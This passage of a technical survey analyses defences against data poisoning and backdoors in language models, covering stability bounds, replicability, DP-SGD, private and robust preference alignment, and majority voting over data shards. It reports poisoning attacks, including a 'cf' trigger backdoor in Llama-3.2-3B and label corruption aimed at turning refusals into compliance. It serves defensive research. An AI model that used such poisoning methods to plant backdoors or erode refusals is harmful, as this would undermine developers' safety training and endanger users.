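Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derive stability from the steps of stochastic gradient descent, each of which uses one randomly chosen example. They compare two training runs that make the same random choices on datasets of n examples that differ in only one. Each step has a 1/n probability of using the differing example, in which case it can increase the distance between the two runs' weights by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L is the greatest possible length of a gradient. At every other step, both runs use the same example, and the distance does not increase if the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is small enough.

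Adding this up over T steps gives an expected distance of at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so

expected change in loss on any input ≤ (2L²/n)·(α₁ + … + α_T).

With 10,000 examples, L = 1 and a step size of 0.01, one pass over the data gives a bound of 0.02 and ten passes give 0.2. Stopping early therefore limits resolution. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, in which early stopping often prevented emergent misalignment, are consistent with this, although their models were far from convex.

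For a fixed number of passes, adding data doesn't tighten the bound, because the number of steps grows in proportion to the dataset and cancels the 1/n. This is consistent with the finding of Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents worked regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. It doesn't explain the finding, because the bound is only an upper limit on an example's influence, and the actual influence may be smaller.

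Without convexity, even the steps that both runs share can push them apart. Each can multiply the distance by up to 1 + α·s, where s measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If α·s is 0.01, the distance could in principle grow by a factor of about 10^43 over 10,000 steps. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that step t is no larger than a/t for some constant a. The two runs are identical until they reach the differing example, which usually takes a long time, and by then the steps are small. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and q = s·a, the bound is

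(1 + 1/q)/(n − 1) · (2aL²)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1)).

For 10,000 examples, 100,000 steps and L = a = 1, this gives about 0.09 when q is 1 and about 9 when q is 100. The second value is useless because the loss never exceeds 1.

Large networks are likely to be in the second situation. A schedule that keeps its steps large for much of training needs a large value of a, and no useful value of s or L is known for a language model. Hardt and colleagues say that gradient clipping, a common practice, limits L, but clipping limits only how far one step can move the weights. The bound also needs a limit on how sharply the loss changes when the weights move, which clipping doesn't provide. DP-SGD avoids this problem by adding noise to the clipped gradients, and its guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the loss.

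### Replicability

Replicability compares an algorithm's results on two training sets that may have no examples in common, whereas stability compares its results on sets that differ in one example. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced replicability in *Reproducibility in Learning* so that one research team could confirm another's result on new data. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every source of data, two runs on independent samples with the same random seed give identical results with probability at least 1 − ρ.

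Their basic method is again the random grid. The means of two large samples from the same source are both close to the true mean, so they are close to each other. The shared seed puts the grid in the same place for both runs, and a boundary seldom falls between two such close means.

Getting identical answers from two runs takes a lot of data. A standard formula gives about 1,060 values for estimating a mean to within 0.05 with a 1% chance of failure. If two runs must also give the identical answer 90% of the time, Impagliazzo and colleagues' formula gives about 193,000. The extra data needed grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the allowed chance that the two runs differ (10% here). They prove that no method can avoid this growth, even on the simple task of telling whether a coin favours heads or tails.

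The shared seed is essential. Global stability is the probability that two runs agree without one, and Hopkins and Moran (2025) report in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* that it cannot exceed one half for any non-trivial task. In the coin example, the learner's answer has to change somewhere as the bias shifts from tails to heads. Around that point, it gives each answer half the time, so two runs agree with probability ¼ + ¼ = ½.

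An algorithm needs only a little shared randomness to do better. Hopkins and Moran show that if the best global stability for a task is η, then log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) random bits, rounded up, are enough for ρ-replicability. With η = ¼ and ρ = 1%, that is nine bits.

Replicability alone is a poor defence against poisoning. Its guarantee covers data from the same source, which excludes an attacker's examples. The seed also has to be public for others to check the result, so an attacker can work out where the boundaries are. In *Stability is Stable*, Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) extend the guarantee to two slightly different sources, but it then includes a factor of (1 − d)^(2m) for sources a distance d apart and samples of size m. With a distance of 0.1% and 1,000 examples, the factor is about 0.14. They leave open whether better bounds exist.

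Exact agreement is also impossible for some tasks. Hopkins and Moran show that these include every task with infinite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that sees examples one at a time. The dimension is infinite even for finding a cutoff on a continuous line, so every replicable algorithm for that task does no better than guessing on some data source.

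Weaker requirements are easier to meet. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) lets the two resulting models disagree on a small fraction of inputs. This again limits only average disagreement, which could hide a backdoor. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses pointwise replicability, which requires the prediction on each fixed input to be stable across most samples. This suits refusals better, because the two models need to give the same answer to a particular dangerous request but don't need to be identical.

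*The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) considers a learner that chooses from a finite set of H possible rules, one of which fits the data perfectly. The number of examples needed for ordinary learning grows as log H. The paper proves that replicable learning sometimes needs more, and suggests that the number may grow as (log H)^(3/2). If so, a coarser learner, which has fewer rules to choose from, would need fewer extra examples to be replicable.

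A model also makes many decisions at once. If 1,000 independent decisions each have a 1% chance of differing between two runs, the runs will almost certainly differ somewhere. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) gives a simple remedy for a series of T roundings, running each with parameter ρ/T. Because the number of examples needed grows as 1/ρ², k tasks that each need n examples then need about n·k² in total.

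In *Replicable Composition*, Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026) reduced this to about n·k, ignoring logarithmic factors, by coordinating the tasks so that their failures tend to coincide. For 100 tasks, that is a hundredfold reduction. The method works only if all the tasks are known in advance. When each task depends on earlier answers, they prove that n·k² is unavoidable. A developer who plans each stage of training after seeing the results of the last one is in this harder situation.

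### How replicability relates to privacy

Unlike replicability, differential privacy must hold for every possible dataset, including a poisoned one. It is weaker in another respect, because it requires only that changing one example leave the probabilities of the possible results similar, not that the result stay identical.

Despite these differences, Bun and colleagues show that the two are statistically equivalent. An algorithm with either property can be converted into one with the other that solves the same task, given enough data and, in one direction, a finite set of possible results. To get privacy from replicability, they run the replicable algorithm on several separate samples with the same seed, then privately select the most common result. Changing one example affects only one run. The number of runs is of order log(1/δ)/ε, where ε and δ are the privacy parameters. This resembles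 a majority vote over shards, except that the shared seed makes the runs likely to agree exactly.

Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one takes more data than the reverse. If the private algorithm needs n examples, the resulting replicable one needs about n². This gap is real for some tasks, such as estimating the biases of d coins at once. An ordinary algorithm needs about log d samples, a private one about √d and a replicable one about d. With 10,000 coins, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a private algorithm needs about 100 samples and a replicable one about 10,000.

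In *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms*, Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues (2023) prove a similar equivalence for learning to classify. Their proof also covers some infinite sets of results, but it doesn't provide a usable algorithm. They also point out that training on a small random subset easily gives a much weaker form of stability, since any one example will probably be left out. This falls short of differential privacy, but it might help against attacks that need a minimum number of examples. Training on a random tenth of a corpus would keep about 25 of 250 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But it would also discard 90% of the clean text, and an attacker could respond by planting ten times as many documents.

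The equivalence fails when algorithms must run efficiently. Bun and colleagues construct a task from a type of public-key encryption in which anyone can turn one encrypted message into a fresh random encryption of the same message. The algorithm receives many encryptions of a hidden bit (0 or 1) and must output any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can pick one of these encryptions and re-encrypt it. A replicable algorithm would have to output one particular encryption for 0 and another for 1. An eavesdropper could use the public key to learn which output corresponds to which bit, then re-encrypt an intercepted message many times, run the algorithm on the copies and identify the bit from the output. If the encryption is secure, no efficient replicable algorithm for this task exists.

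Bun and colleagues also prove that some such assumption is necessary, because the gap disappears if there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026) write in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* that it is still an open question whether one-way functions alone are enough to create the gap.

Noivirt and colleagues give the first efficient replicable learner for parities that works on any source of noise-free data. In a parity task, the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. Averages over the data give almost no information about that subset. Earlier efficient replicable learners worked only on tasks that can be solved from averages, or on restricted kinds of data. The new learner counts how often each candidate structure appears in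 the data and keeps the candidates whose counts exceed a random cutoff. Two runs keep the same candidates unless the cutoff falls between the two runs' counts for some candidate, just as two rounded means agree unless a rounding boundary falls between them.

Converting a replicable algorithm into a private one takes less computation than the reverse, and is the useful direction against data poisoning. Every efficient replicable algorithm yields an efficient private one, whose guarantee still holds when an attacker has chosen some of the training examples.

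## Differential privacy as a limit on each example's influence

Differential privacy applies to training procedures that use randomness, usually by adding noise, so that the same data can produce many different models. It limits how much the probabilities of those models can change when one training example changes. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use the standard definition. A learner M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and for every set S of possible models,

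P( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) is in S ) + δ.

Let S be the set of models that comply with one particular dangerous request, and suppose training on the clean data produces such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who changes one example can raise this to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the multiplier e^ε is almost 3,000 and the definition rules out very little. The term δ is a small probability added to the bound after multiplying by e^ε. Developers usually set it well below 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

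S can be any set of models, including those that respond in a particular way to a prompt containing a trigger. The guarantee therefore covers backdoors, which measures of average stability miss.

### One step of DP-SGD

Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in 2016, and it is now the usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch and compute the gradient g of the loss separately for each example.
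2. Multiply each gradient by min(1, C/|g|). This clips any gradient longer than the threshold C to length C and leaves shorter ones alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose C and σ are both 1 and the batch holds 100 examples. DP-SGD clips a poisoned example's gradient from length 50 to length 1. Removing that example would change the sum by at most 1, which is about the size of the noise in that direction, so its effect is hard to tell from chance. If all 100 gradients point the same way, however, their sum can reach length 100, far above the noise. DP-SGD therefore obscures the influence of a single example but preserves patterns that many examples share, including any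 that an attacker plants in enough of them.

The noise also explains why DP-SGD needs a δ above zero. If one example shifts the centre of the noise by C, the probabilities of landing at distance x from the old centre, with and without the shift, have the ratio

exp( (2xC − C²) / (2σ²C²) ).

With C = σ = 1, the ratio is 1 halfway between the two centres and about 12 at x = 3, and it keeps growing as x increases, so no finite ε covers every result. Results with very large ratios are rare, and δ accounts for them.

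Every training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so ε grows during training. It grows more slowly when batches are random, because any one example is absent from most of them. According to Northeastern University's *Lecture17 Notes*, the moments accountant, Abadi and colleagues' method for adding up the privacy loss, gives a tighter upper bound on the total than earlier work did.

### From one example to many

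An attacker who changes k examples makes k single changes in a row. With δ = 0, each change multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). This property is called group privacy.

Ma and colleagues use it to limit what a poisoner can achieve. Their attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that the algorithm will actually draw. Each possible model has a cost to the attacker, such as its distance from the model the attacker wants, and J is the expected cost. If costs are never negative, the expected cost equals the probability that the cost exceeds a, added up over all levels a:

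J(D) = ∫ P(cost > a) da.

Poisoning k examples can shrink each of these probabilities by at most a factor of e^(kε), so the same holds for their total:

J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data).

To reduce the expected cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε examples.

At ε = 2, the value Google reported for its privately trained language model VaultGemma, one changed example can reduce the cost by a factor of at most 7.4, and two can reduce it by at most 55. The guarantee therefore rules out a tenfold reduction only when a single example changes. To rule it out for 250 examples, the number of documents that was enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining, ε would have to be about ln(10)/250, or 0.009.

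For refusals, the bound is easier to apply to the probability that training produces a model that complies. Poisoning k examples can multiply this probability by at most e^(kε). If the probability is 1% on clean data and ε is 1, four changed examples can raise it to at most about 55%, and with five the bound exceeds 100%. If it starts at one in a million, it stays below 45% even after 13 changes. A lower starting probability therefore gives more protection, but at this ε a tenfold reduction offsets only about 2.3 more changed examples.

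A positive δ weakens the guarantee further. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, give the extra term for k changes as

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1),

because each further change multiplies the allowance left by the earlier ones. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this term is 0.13 after ten changes and exceeds 1 after 13. From then on there is no guarantee, however unlikely compliance was at the start.

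Real attacks may fall far short of these limits. Ma and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the most damaging changes to the training data of a simple classifier, with 317 training points and ε = 0.1. Changing ten points achieved little. In one test, the expected cost was 3.43 with ten points changed and 1.20 with all 317 changed, a reduction by a factor of about three, whereas the theorem would have allowed a factor of more than 10^13. Ma and colleagues suggest that better attacks may exist, but also that the bound is loose because it relies only on the definition of privacy and not on how a particular learner works.

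### A backdoor in a privately trained language model

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, tested DP-SGD against a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They trained it to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using a low-rank adapter and a small output layer that chooses the label. The dataset, SST-2, has 67,349 training records. To poison a record, they inserted the string "cf" at a random position and gave the record the label that the attacker wanted. The attack succeeds on a test sentence if adding "cf" makes the model choose that label. They repeated each setting five times, with these average results:

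| Poisoned records | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

With 67 poisoned records, DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor that otherwise worked nearly every time. With 673, it cut the success rate to about half, and with 3,367 it did not really help. An ordinary model trained on clean data was 95.8% accurate. Private training lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1.

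Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows the group-privacy bound, which is strong for a few records and weakens as their number grows. But the bound is far too weak to explain the measured protection. At ε = 1, changing 67 records can multiply a probability by e^67, or about 10^29, so the guarantee would allow the attack to succeed every time. Changing six records still allows a factor of 403, and the factor stays below ten only when at most two records change.

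Comparing the two privacy settings gives another reason to doubt this explanation. The number of changes the bound covers is inversely proportional to ε, so a model trained at ε = 1 should withstand about eight times as many poisoned records as one trained at ε = 8. In the experiment, the success rates at the two settings were within five percentage points of each other for every number of poisoned records tested. Most of the protection seems to come from something both settings share.

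Waheed and colleagues also describe a mechanism that fits the results better. They regard the 67 records as outliers, which clipping and noise suppress, and the 3,367 records as a larger group whose gradients point in a similar direction and add up despite the limit on each record. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary clipping and noise separately. It also used only one dataset size, so we can't tell whether the protection depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share (0.1% for 67 records and 1% for 673).

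A simpler defence worked better against the larger attacks. ONION uses a language model to find and delete words that seem out of place, and Waheed and colleagues applied it to both the training data and the test sentences. It kept the attack's success rate near 8% however many records they poisoned, and lowered accuracy by about two points. But it relies on the trigger being conspicuous, as "cf" is in a film review. A trigger made of ordinary words or a writing style would be harder to delete, whereas DP-SGD limits a poisoned example's influence whatever the trigger.

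### Clipping or noise

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, varied clipping and noise separately, though on much smaller models. They had found that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. Whether clipping or noise helped depended on the attack.

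Clipping gradients was enough to defend against randomly flipped labels. The team trained a classifier to tell dresses from coats and added poisoned examples equal in number to 40% of the clean ones. This lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 2.8% and the clipped model's by 1.1%. Adding noise to the clipped gradients gave worse results than clipping alone.

A second attack used a single poisoned example, designed to look harmless, to make the model misclassify one chosen input. On a dataset of shopping records, strong clipping reduced the attack success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%. On small photographs, it reduced the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise gave about the same protection, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

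Clipping alone did not stop an attacker who could add several poisoned examples. The attack's success rate stayed above 94%, although the attacker needed about five examples on average instead of one. In one model, adding noise lowered the success rate to 7.1% and raised the average number of examples required to 27.5, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy.

Several poisoned examples are hard to stop because their effects add up. Clipping limits each poisoned gradient to length C, but k of them in the same batch can still push the weights by kC. Noise can hide a push of that size in a single step, but the noise partly cancels out over many steps. If a push of length C recurs in T steps, it adds up to TC, while independent noise adds up to only about √T·σC. After 100 such steps with σ = 1, the push is ten times as large as the noise.

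Waheed and colleagues cite this work as attributing the protection to clipping alone. That is true for flipped labels, but noise improved the trade-off against single poisoned examples, and only noise stopped attacks that used several poisoned examples.

Neither measure worked against Hong and colleagues' strongest attack, which poisoned the training data with thousands of copies of three images. The attack reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by 17.8% and that of one of the clipped models by 21.7%. Hong and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic, and removing duplicates would probably stop it.

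Their experiments also suggest that the limit should apply at the stage where the poisoned examples enter. They trained a model on clean shopping records, then trained it further on data that included poisoned examples. Using DP-SGD at either stage lowered the success rate of the single-example attack from 46.6% to about 17%. When the attacker could use several examples, DP-SGD in the first stage left the success rate at 100%, while DP-SGD in the second lowered it to 61.6%.

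### Private models that are easier to attack

Oprea and Jagielski argue that differential privacy is not itself a defence against poisoning, and that clipping may explain why DP-SGD often helps. To test privacy without clipping, they trained a handwritten-digit classifier with objective perturbation, a private method that adds noise to the loss function. The attacker replaced five training images with mislabelled copies of a target image.

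They measured vulnerability by the loss on the target image, scaled so that 0 means the defence undid the attack completely and 1 means it did no better than ordinary training. The median was 9.2 at ε = 2 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so the private models were much more vulnerable than ordinarily trained ones, and stricter privacy increased the vulnerability. With clipping but no noise, the median was 0.24 at the best setting, though even then clipping beat ordinary training in only 60% of cases.

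These results are compatible with the theorem of Ma and colleagues, which limits the difference between private models trained on clean and on poisoned data, because both models can be bad. Oprea and Jagielski found that the images most vulnerable to poisoning were also those that private models most often got wrong without any attack, with a correlation of −0.83 between poisoning damage and private accuracy. In the case of refusals, a private model might be unsafe even if poisoning had no effect on it, because it might comply with a rare dangerous request 60% of the time with or without poisoned data.

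This is most likely to happen with rare requests. If only a few training examples teach a model to refuse a certain kind of request, DP-SGD limits their influence just as it would limit the influence of a few poisoned examples, because it does not distinguish rare but correct examples from malicious ones.

### Decisions that depend on the noise

Retraining a private model can also change its decisions when the data stay the same. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially-Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) compared models with the same training data and level of privacy that differed only in the random noise used in training. For some inputs, the decision varied drastically from one training run to the next. Stricter privacy increased this disagreement, which affected some people and demographic groups more than others.

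The effect is easiest to calculate for output perturbation, one of the three private methods in the study, which trains a model normally and then adds noise to the finished weights. In a linear classifier, Gaussian noise in the weights produces Gaussian noise in the score, with standard deviation s. If the score without noise is exactly at the threshold, both decisions are equally likely. At a distance of s from the threshold, the noise reverses the decision in about 16% of runs, and at 2s in about 2%. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a reversal, so at a distance of s they disagree about 27% of the time.

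A training procedure can be insensitive to its data without being repeatable. Suppose a procedure ignores its data and tosses a coin to decide whether the model will refuse each kind of request. Its ε is 0, the strictest possible privacy, because changing the data has no effect. But two runs agree on any given request only half the time. Replicable algorithms use a shared random seed to make runs agree. If a private procedure's seed were public, that would undermine its protection, because an attacker could work out the noise.

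Users of a single released model won't notice this, since its weights are fixed. But chance may have decided whether the model refuses a request near the boundary, and the next version may do the opposite even if it is trained on the same data. Developers can measure the problem by training several times, though this would be expensive for a large language model. Kulynych and colleagues derive how many runs are needed for a reliable estimate.

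Combining several private models would make the decisions more repeatable, but it would also weaken the privacy guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add, so ten models with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1. To keep the total fixed, each model must therefore be noisier than a single model that uses the whole ε.

### Preference labels that are both private and corrupted

Developers can also add noise to the labels before training. Preference labels, for example, can reveal an annotator's personal views. Under local differential privacy, noise is added to each label before the developer sees it. The standard method for two possible labels is randomized response, which flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), or about 27% at ε = 1.

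The developer knows the flipping rate and can correct for it. Random flips pull the shares of the two labels towards 50%, and shrink the distance from 50% by a factor of

c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The developer multiplies the observed distance by c, which is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and about 20 at ε = 0.1. The result is correct on average.

In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) studied what happens if an attacker also corrupts a fraction α of the labels. The damage depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the random flips. Suppose annotators prefer a refusal in 80% of pairs, ε is 1, and the attacker changes 5% of all labels from refusing to complying.

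- If the attacker acts first, the share of labels for refusing falls to 75%. The random flips and the correction then cancel out on average, and the developer's estimate is 75%.
- If the random flips come first, they reduce the observed share from 80% to 63.9%, and the attacker lowers it to 58.9%. The correction treats the attacker's labels like all the others and magnifies their effect, so the estimate is 69.2%.

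The same attack shifts the estimate by 5 points if it happens before the noise is added and by 10.8 points if it happens after. At ε = 0.1, an attack after the noise would shift the estimate by 100 points. Stronger privacy for annotators can therefore make the system easier to poison if the attacker can change the labels after the noise is added.

Zhou and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for DPO and for reinforcement learning from a reward model, assuming that rewards or log-probabilities are linear in known features. The loss of reward from corruption is at most of order √α when corruption comes first and c·√α when it comes last. Having only n labels adds an error of order c·√(d/n) in both cases, where d is the number of features. More data reduces this error but not the loss from corruption.

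They also tested the order of events on GPT2-large, a small language model, using 1,697 synthetic preferences between low-risk and high-risk financial advice. A larger model judged how often the trained model's answers beat those from before preference tuning. With 10% of labels corrupted and ε = 0.5, the win rate was 64.4% when corruption came first and 58.6% when it came last. At ε = 1, the rates were 69.6% and 65.4%, but results varied by about five points between runs, so that difference is only weak evidence that the order matters.

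*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) extended the theory beyond linear models. It replaced DPO's logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. A single wrong label can produce an arbitrarily large logarithmic loss, but its squared loss is at most 1. The guarantee still depended on whether labels were corrupted before or after privacy noise was added.

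They also analysed central differential privacy, in which the developer sees the original labels and adds randomness during training. Any corruption of the labels therefore comes before the noise, and the errors from privacy and corruption add up. DP-SGD also adds its noise during training, so it avoids the less favourable order, in which corruption comes after the noise. The algorithm in their proof picks a model at random, favouring those with a low loss, and would be impractical for large models.

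Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, proved a stronger guarantee for the same approach than its inventors had. The loss from corruption is at most of order α if corruption comes first and c·α if it comes last. They argue that the extra factor c is unavoidable because it appears even in the simpler problem of estimating an average. They also proved the first such bounds for online training, in which annotators compare answers that the model generates as it learns, and found that the order has the same effect.

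These bounds all depend on the share of corrupted labels, so the damage from 250 bad labels should shrink as the dataset grows, unlike the damage from the 250 poisoned documents in pretraining. But like average stability, these bounds can miss a targeted attack, because they apply to the average reward over ordinary prompts. In the linear analysis, the attacker can inspect every pair before choosing which labels to change, and could use all 250 changes on one rare kind of dangerous request.

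## Splitting the training data and taking a majority vote

DP-SGD limits an example's influence by altering every step of training. Developers can instead split the data into, say, 50 parts, train an ordinary model on each part, and let the models vote. Each example is used to train only one model, so adding or removing it can change at most one of the 50 votes.

### From private statistics to a defence against poisoning

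The idea comes from research on privacy. Publishing a statistic privately requires knowing how much a single person's record could change it, which is hard to work out for a complicated computation. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2007) avoids this problem with a method called sample-and-aggregate. The method runs the computation separately on many small random samples of the database, combines the results with a median or something similar, and adds noise. Each record appears in few samples, so it can change few of the results. If two thirds of the results lie in a short interval, the median stays in that interval as long as fewer than a sixth of all the results change.

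In this version, a record could still appear in several samples. According to *Chorus* (2018), Smith later defined the method with disjoint samples, so each record affects exactly one result.

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to neural networks. "Teacher" models trained on disjoint parts of a private dataset labelled public examples by a noisy vote. A "student" model, the only model users can access, then learned from those labels. The noise is necessary for privacy because a single teacher can decide a close vote. When the lead is wide, the noise rarely changes the winner, and the result reveals little about any one teacher's data. For a student that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, taking this into account in the privacy analysis lowered ε from 5.80 to 2.04.

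Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), Levine and Feizi's method, keeps the vote but adds no noise. This gives up privacy in exchange for an exact guarantee against poisoning.

### The algorithm and its certificate

DPA works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example's content, and use it to assign the example to one of m disjoint shards. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by m and took the remainder.
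2. Sort the examples within each shard, fix the random seed and train one model on the shard.
3. Show each new input to all m models and return the label with the most votes. Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed order.

The hash that assigns an example to a shard must not depend on the other examples. If developers filled the shards in order of arrival, inserting one example at the start could shift all the later examples and change every shard. Sorting the examples in each shard and fixing the random seed ensure that an unchanged shard produces exactly the same model.

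If an attacker adds or removes k examples, at most k shards change, because each example belongs to one shard. Only the models trained on those shards can change their votes. At worst, each of them switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore remains at least one, and the winner stays the same.

Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 to refuse a request. After 12 changes to the training data, the worst possible result is 26 to 24, which is still a refusal. A 13th change could produce a tie, so the certificate covers 12 changes, or 13 if ties go to refusing. Replacing an example counts as two changes, so 12 changes amount to six replacements.

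Developers could also require more than a simple majority for complying. If the system complies only when at least 40 of the 50 models vote to comply, it still refuses the same request after 27 changes. But three changes could then make it refuse a harmless request that 42 models had voted to answer.

The developer has only a dataset that an attacker may already have altered. The proof still applies because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If the vote on the altered data has a lead of 2k + 1 and the attacker made at most k changes, the clean data would have given the same answer.

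The certificate also covers backdoors, because it applies to any input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection works only if the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. If a strange phrase makes even cleanly trained models answer wrongly, the certificate preserves the wrong answer.

### Why a lead in votes means more than a high score

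The vote is a coarse function of the training data. With 50 models and two possible labels, the decision depends only on how many models predict each label. Each model can still be as sensitive to small changes in its own shard as any other neural network, but those changes affect the count only if they change the label the model predicts.

Rounding an average works because no single number can move the average far. No such limit is known for a neural network's score, so nobody can say how many training examples it would take to move a refusal score from 0.99 to a threshold of 0.5. Voting replaces this score with a share of the votes, which adding or removing one example can change by at most 1/50. We can therefore use the winning decision's lead to calculate the minimum number of examples that would have to be added or removed to change the decision, without assuming anything about convexity,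 step sizes or gradients.

Even with voting, a single change to the training data can alter the result when the vote is close, for example by turning 26 to 24 into a tie. But the system can calculate the lead for every answer, so it could pass close votes to a person or treat them as refusals.

Large certificates require many shards. In the pretraining experiments, 250 documents created a backdoor. To cover that many insertions, the lead must be at least 501 votes, so even a unanimous vote requires 501 models. If developers divided Olmo 3 Instruct's fine-tuning prompts among 501 shards, each model would get about 4,300 prompts, of which about 220 would concern safety.

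Developers could also assign whole sources to shards by hashing the source's name instead of the text. The certificate would then apply to a number of corrupted sources, however many examples each contributes. But there could be no more shards than sources, and Olmo's fine-tuning data has only 22 sources.

### What voting cost on small images

Levine and Feizi tested DPA in 2020 on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The last column of the table gives the number of training images that can be added or removed while the vote stays correct on at least half of the test images.

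| Dataset | Shards | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none (under half correct) |

More shards mean more votes but less data for each model. On MNIST, 20 images per shard were enough for an accurate vote, but on CIFAR-10, which is harder, accuracy fell quickly as the number of shards grew.

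The last column understates the benefit of extra shards on CIFAR-10, because with 250 shards the vote was right on barely more than half of the images even before any training data changed. Later measurements in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) show the trade-off better. Against 10 changes, 50 shards gave correct and certified answers on 46.4% of test images and 250 shards on 44.3%. Against 20 changes, the figures were 19.4% and 34.0%.

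The MNIST results also depend on having ten possible answers. With 3,000 shards, a single model was wrong about half the time, but the errors were spread over nine wrong digits, so the right digit usually kept a clear lead. A choice between refusing and complying has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken vote goes to it. If each model is right half the time on a request, the expected result is a tie. Each model that votes on refusals must therefore be much more accurate than the MNIST models were.

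Levine and Feizi also found a version that defends against attackers who can change labels but not images, and it loses much less accuracy. All the models share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and each uses only the labels in its own shard. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, the vote was 89.0% accurate, twice as accurate as plain DPA. For at least half of the test images, it withstood 392 changed training labels.

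The closest equivalent for a language model would be to fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model on separate shards. Each copy would start with most of its abilities, so splitting the fine-tuning data might do little harm. But the certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data, since a backdoor in the pretrained model would be present in every copy.

### Getting more protection from the same data

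The proof of DPA assumes that every change to the training data has the worst possible effect on the vote. Later methods obtain larger certificates through a closer analysis of the votes. Wang, Levine and Feizi's Finite Aggregation trains d times as many models and uses each example in d of them instead of one. Each model therefore still trains on the same amount of data, and each example still reaches the same share of the models.

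In DPA, an attacker can choose to target only shards whose models vote for the winner, so each change reduces the lead by two votes. In Finite Aggregation, each change reaches d models together, and some of these may already be voting against the winner. In the 38-to-12 vote, if every group of models sharing an example splits in the same proportion, one change closes the gap by the equivalent of 1.52 votes in 50 instead of two, and the refusal survives 17 changes instead of 12. This is the best case, and the measured gains were smaller. With 50 shards and d = 32, the share of CIFAR-10 images with correct answers certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. Accuracy without an attack was about the same, but the method required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

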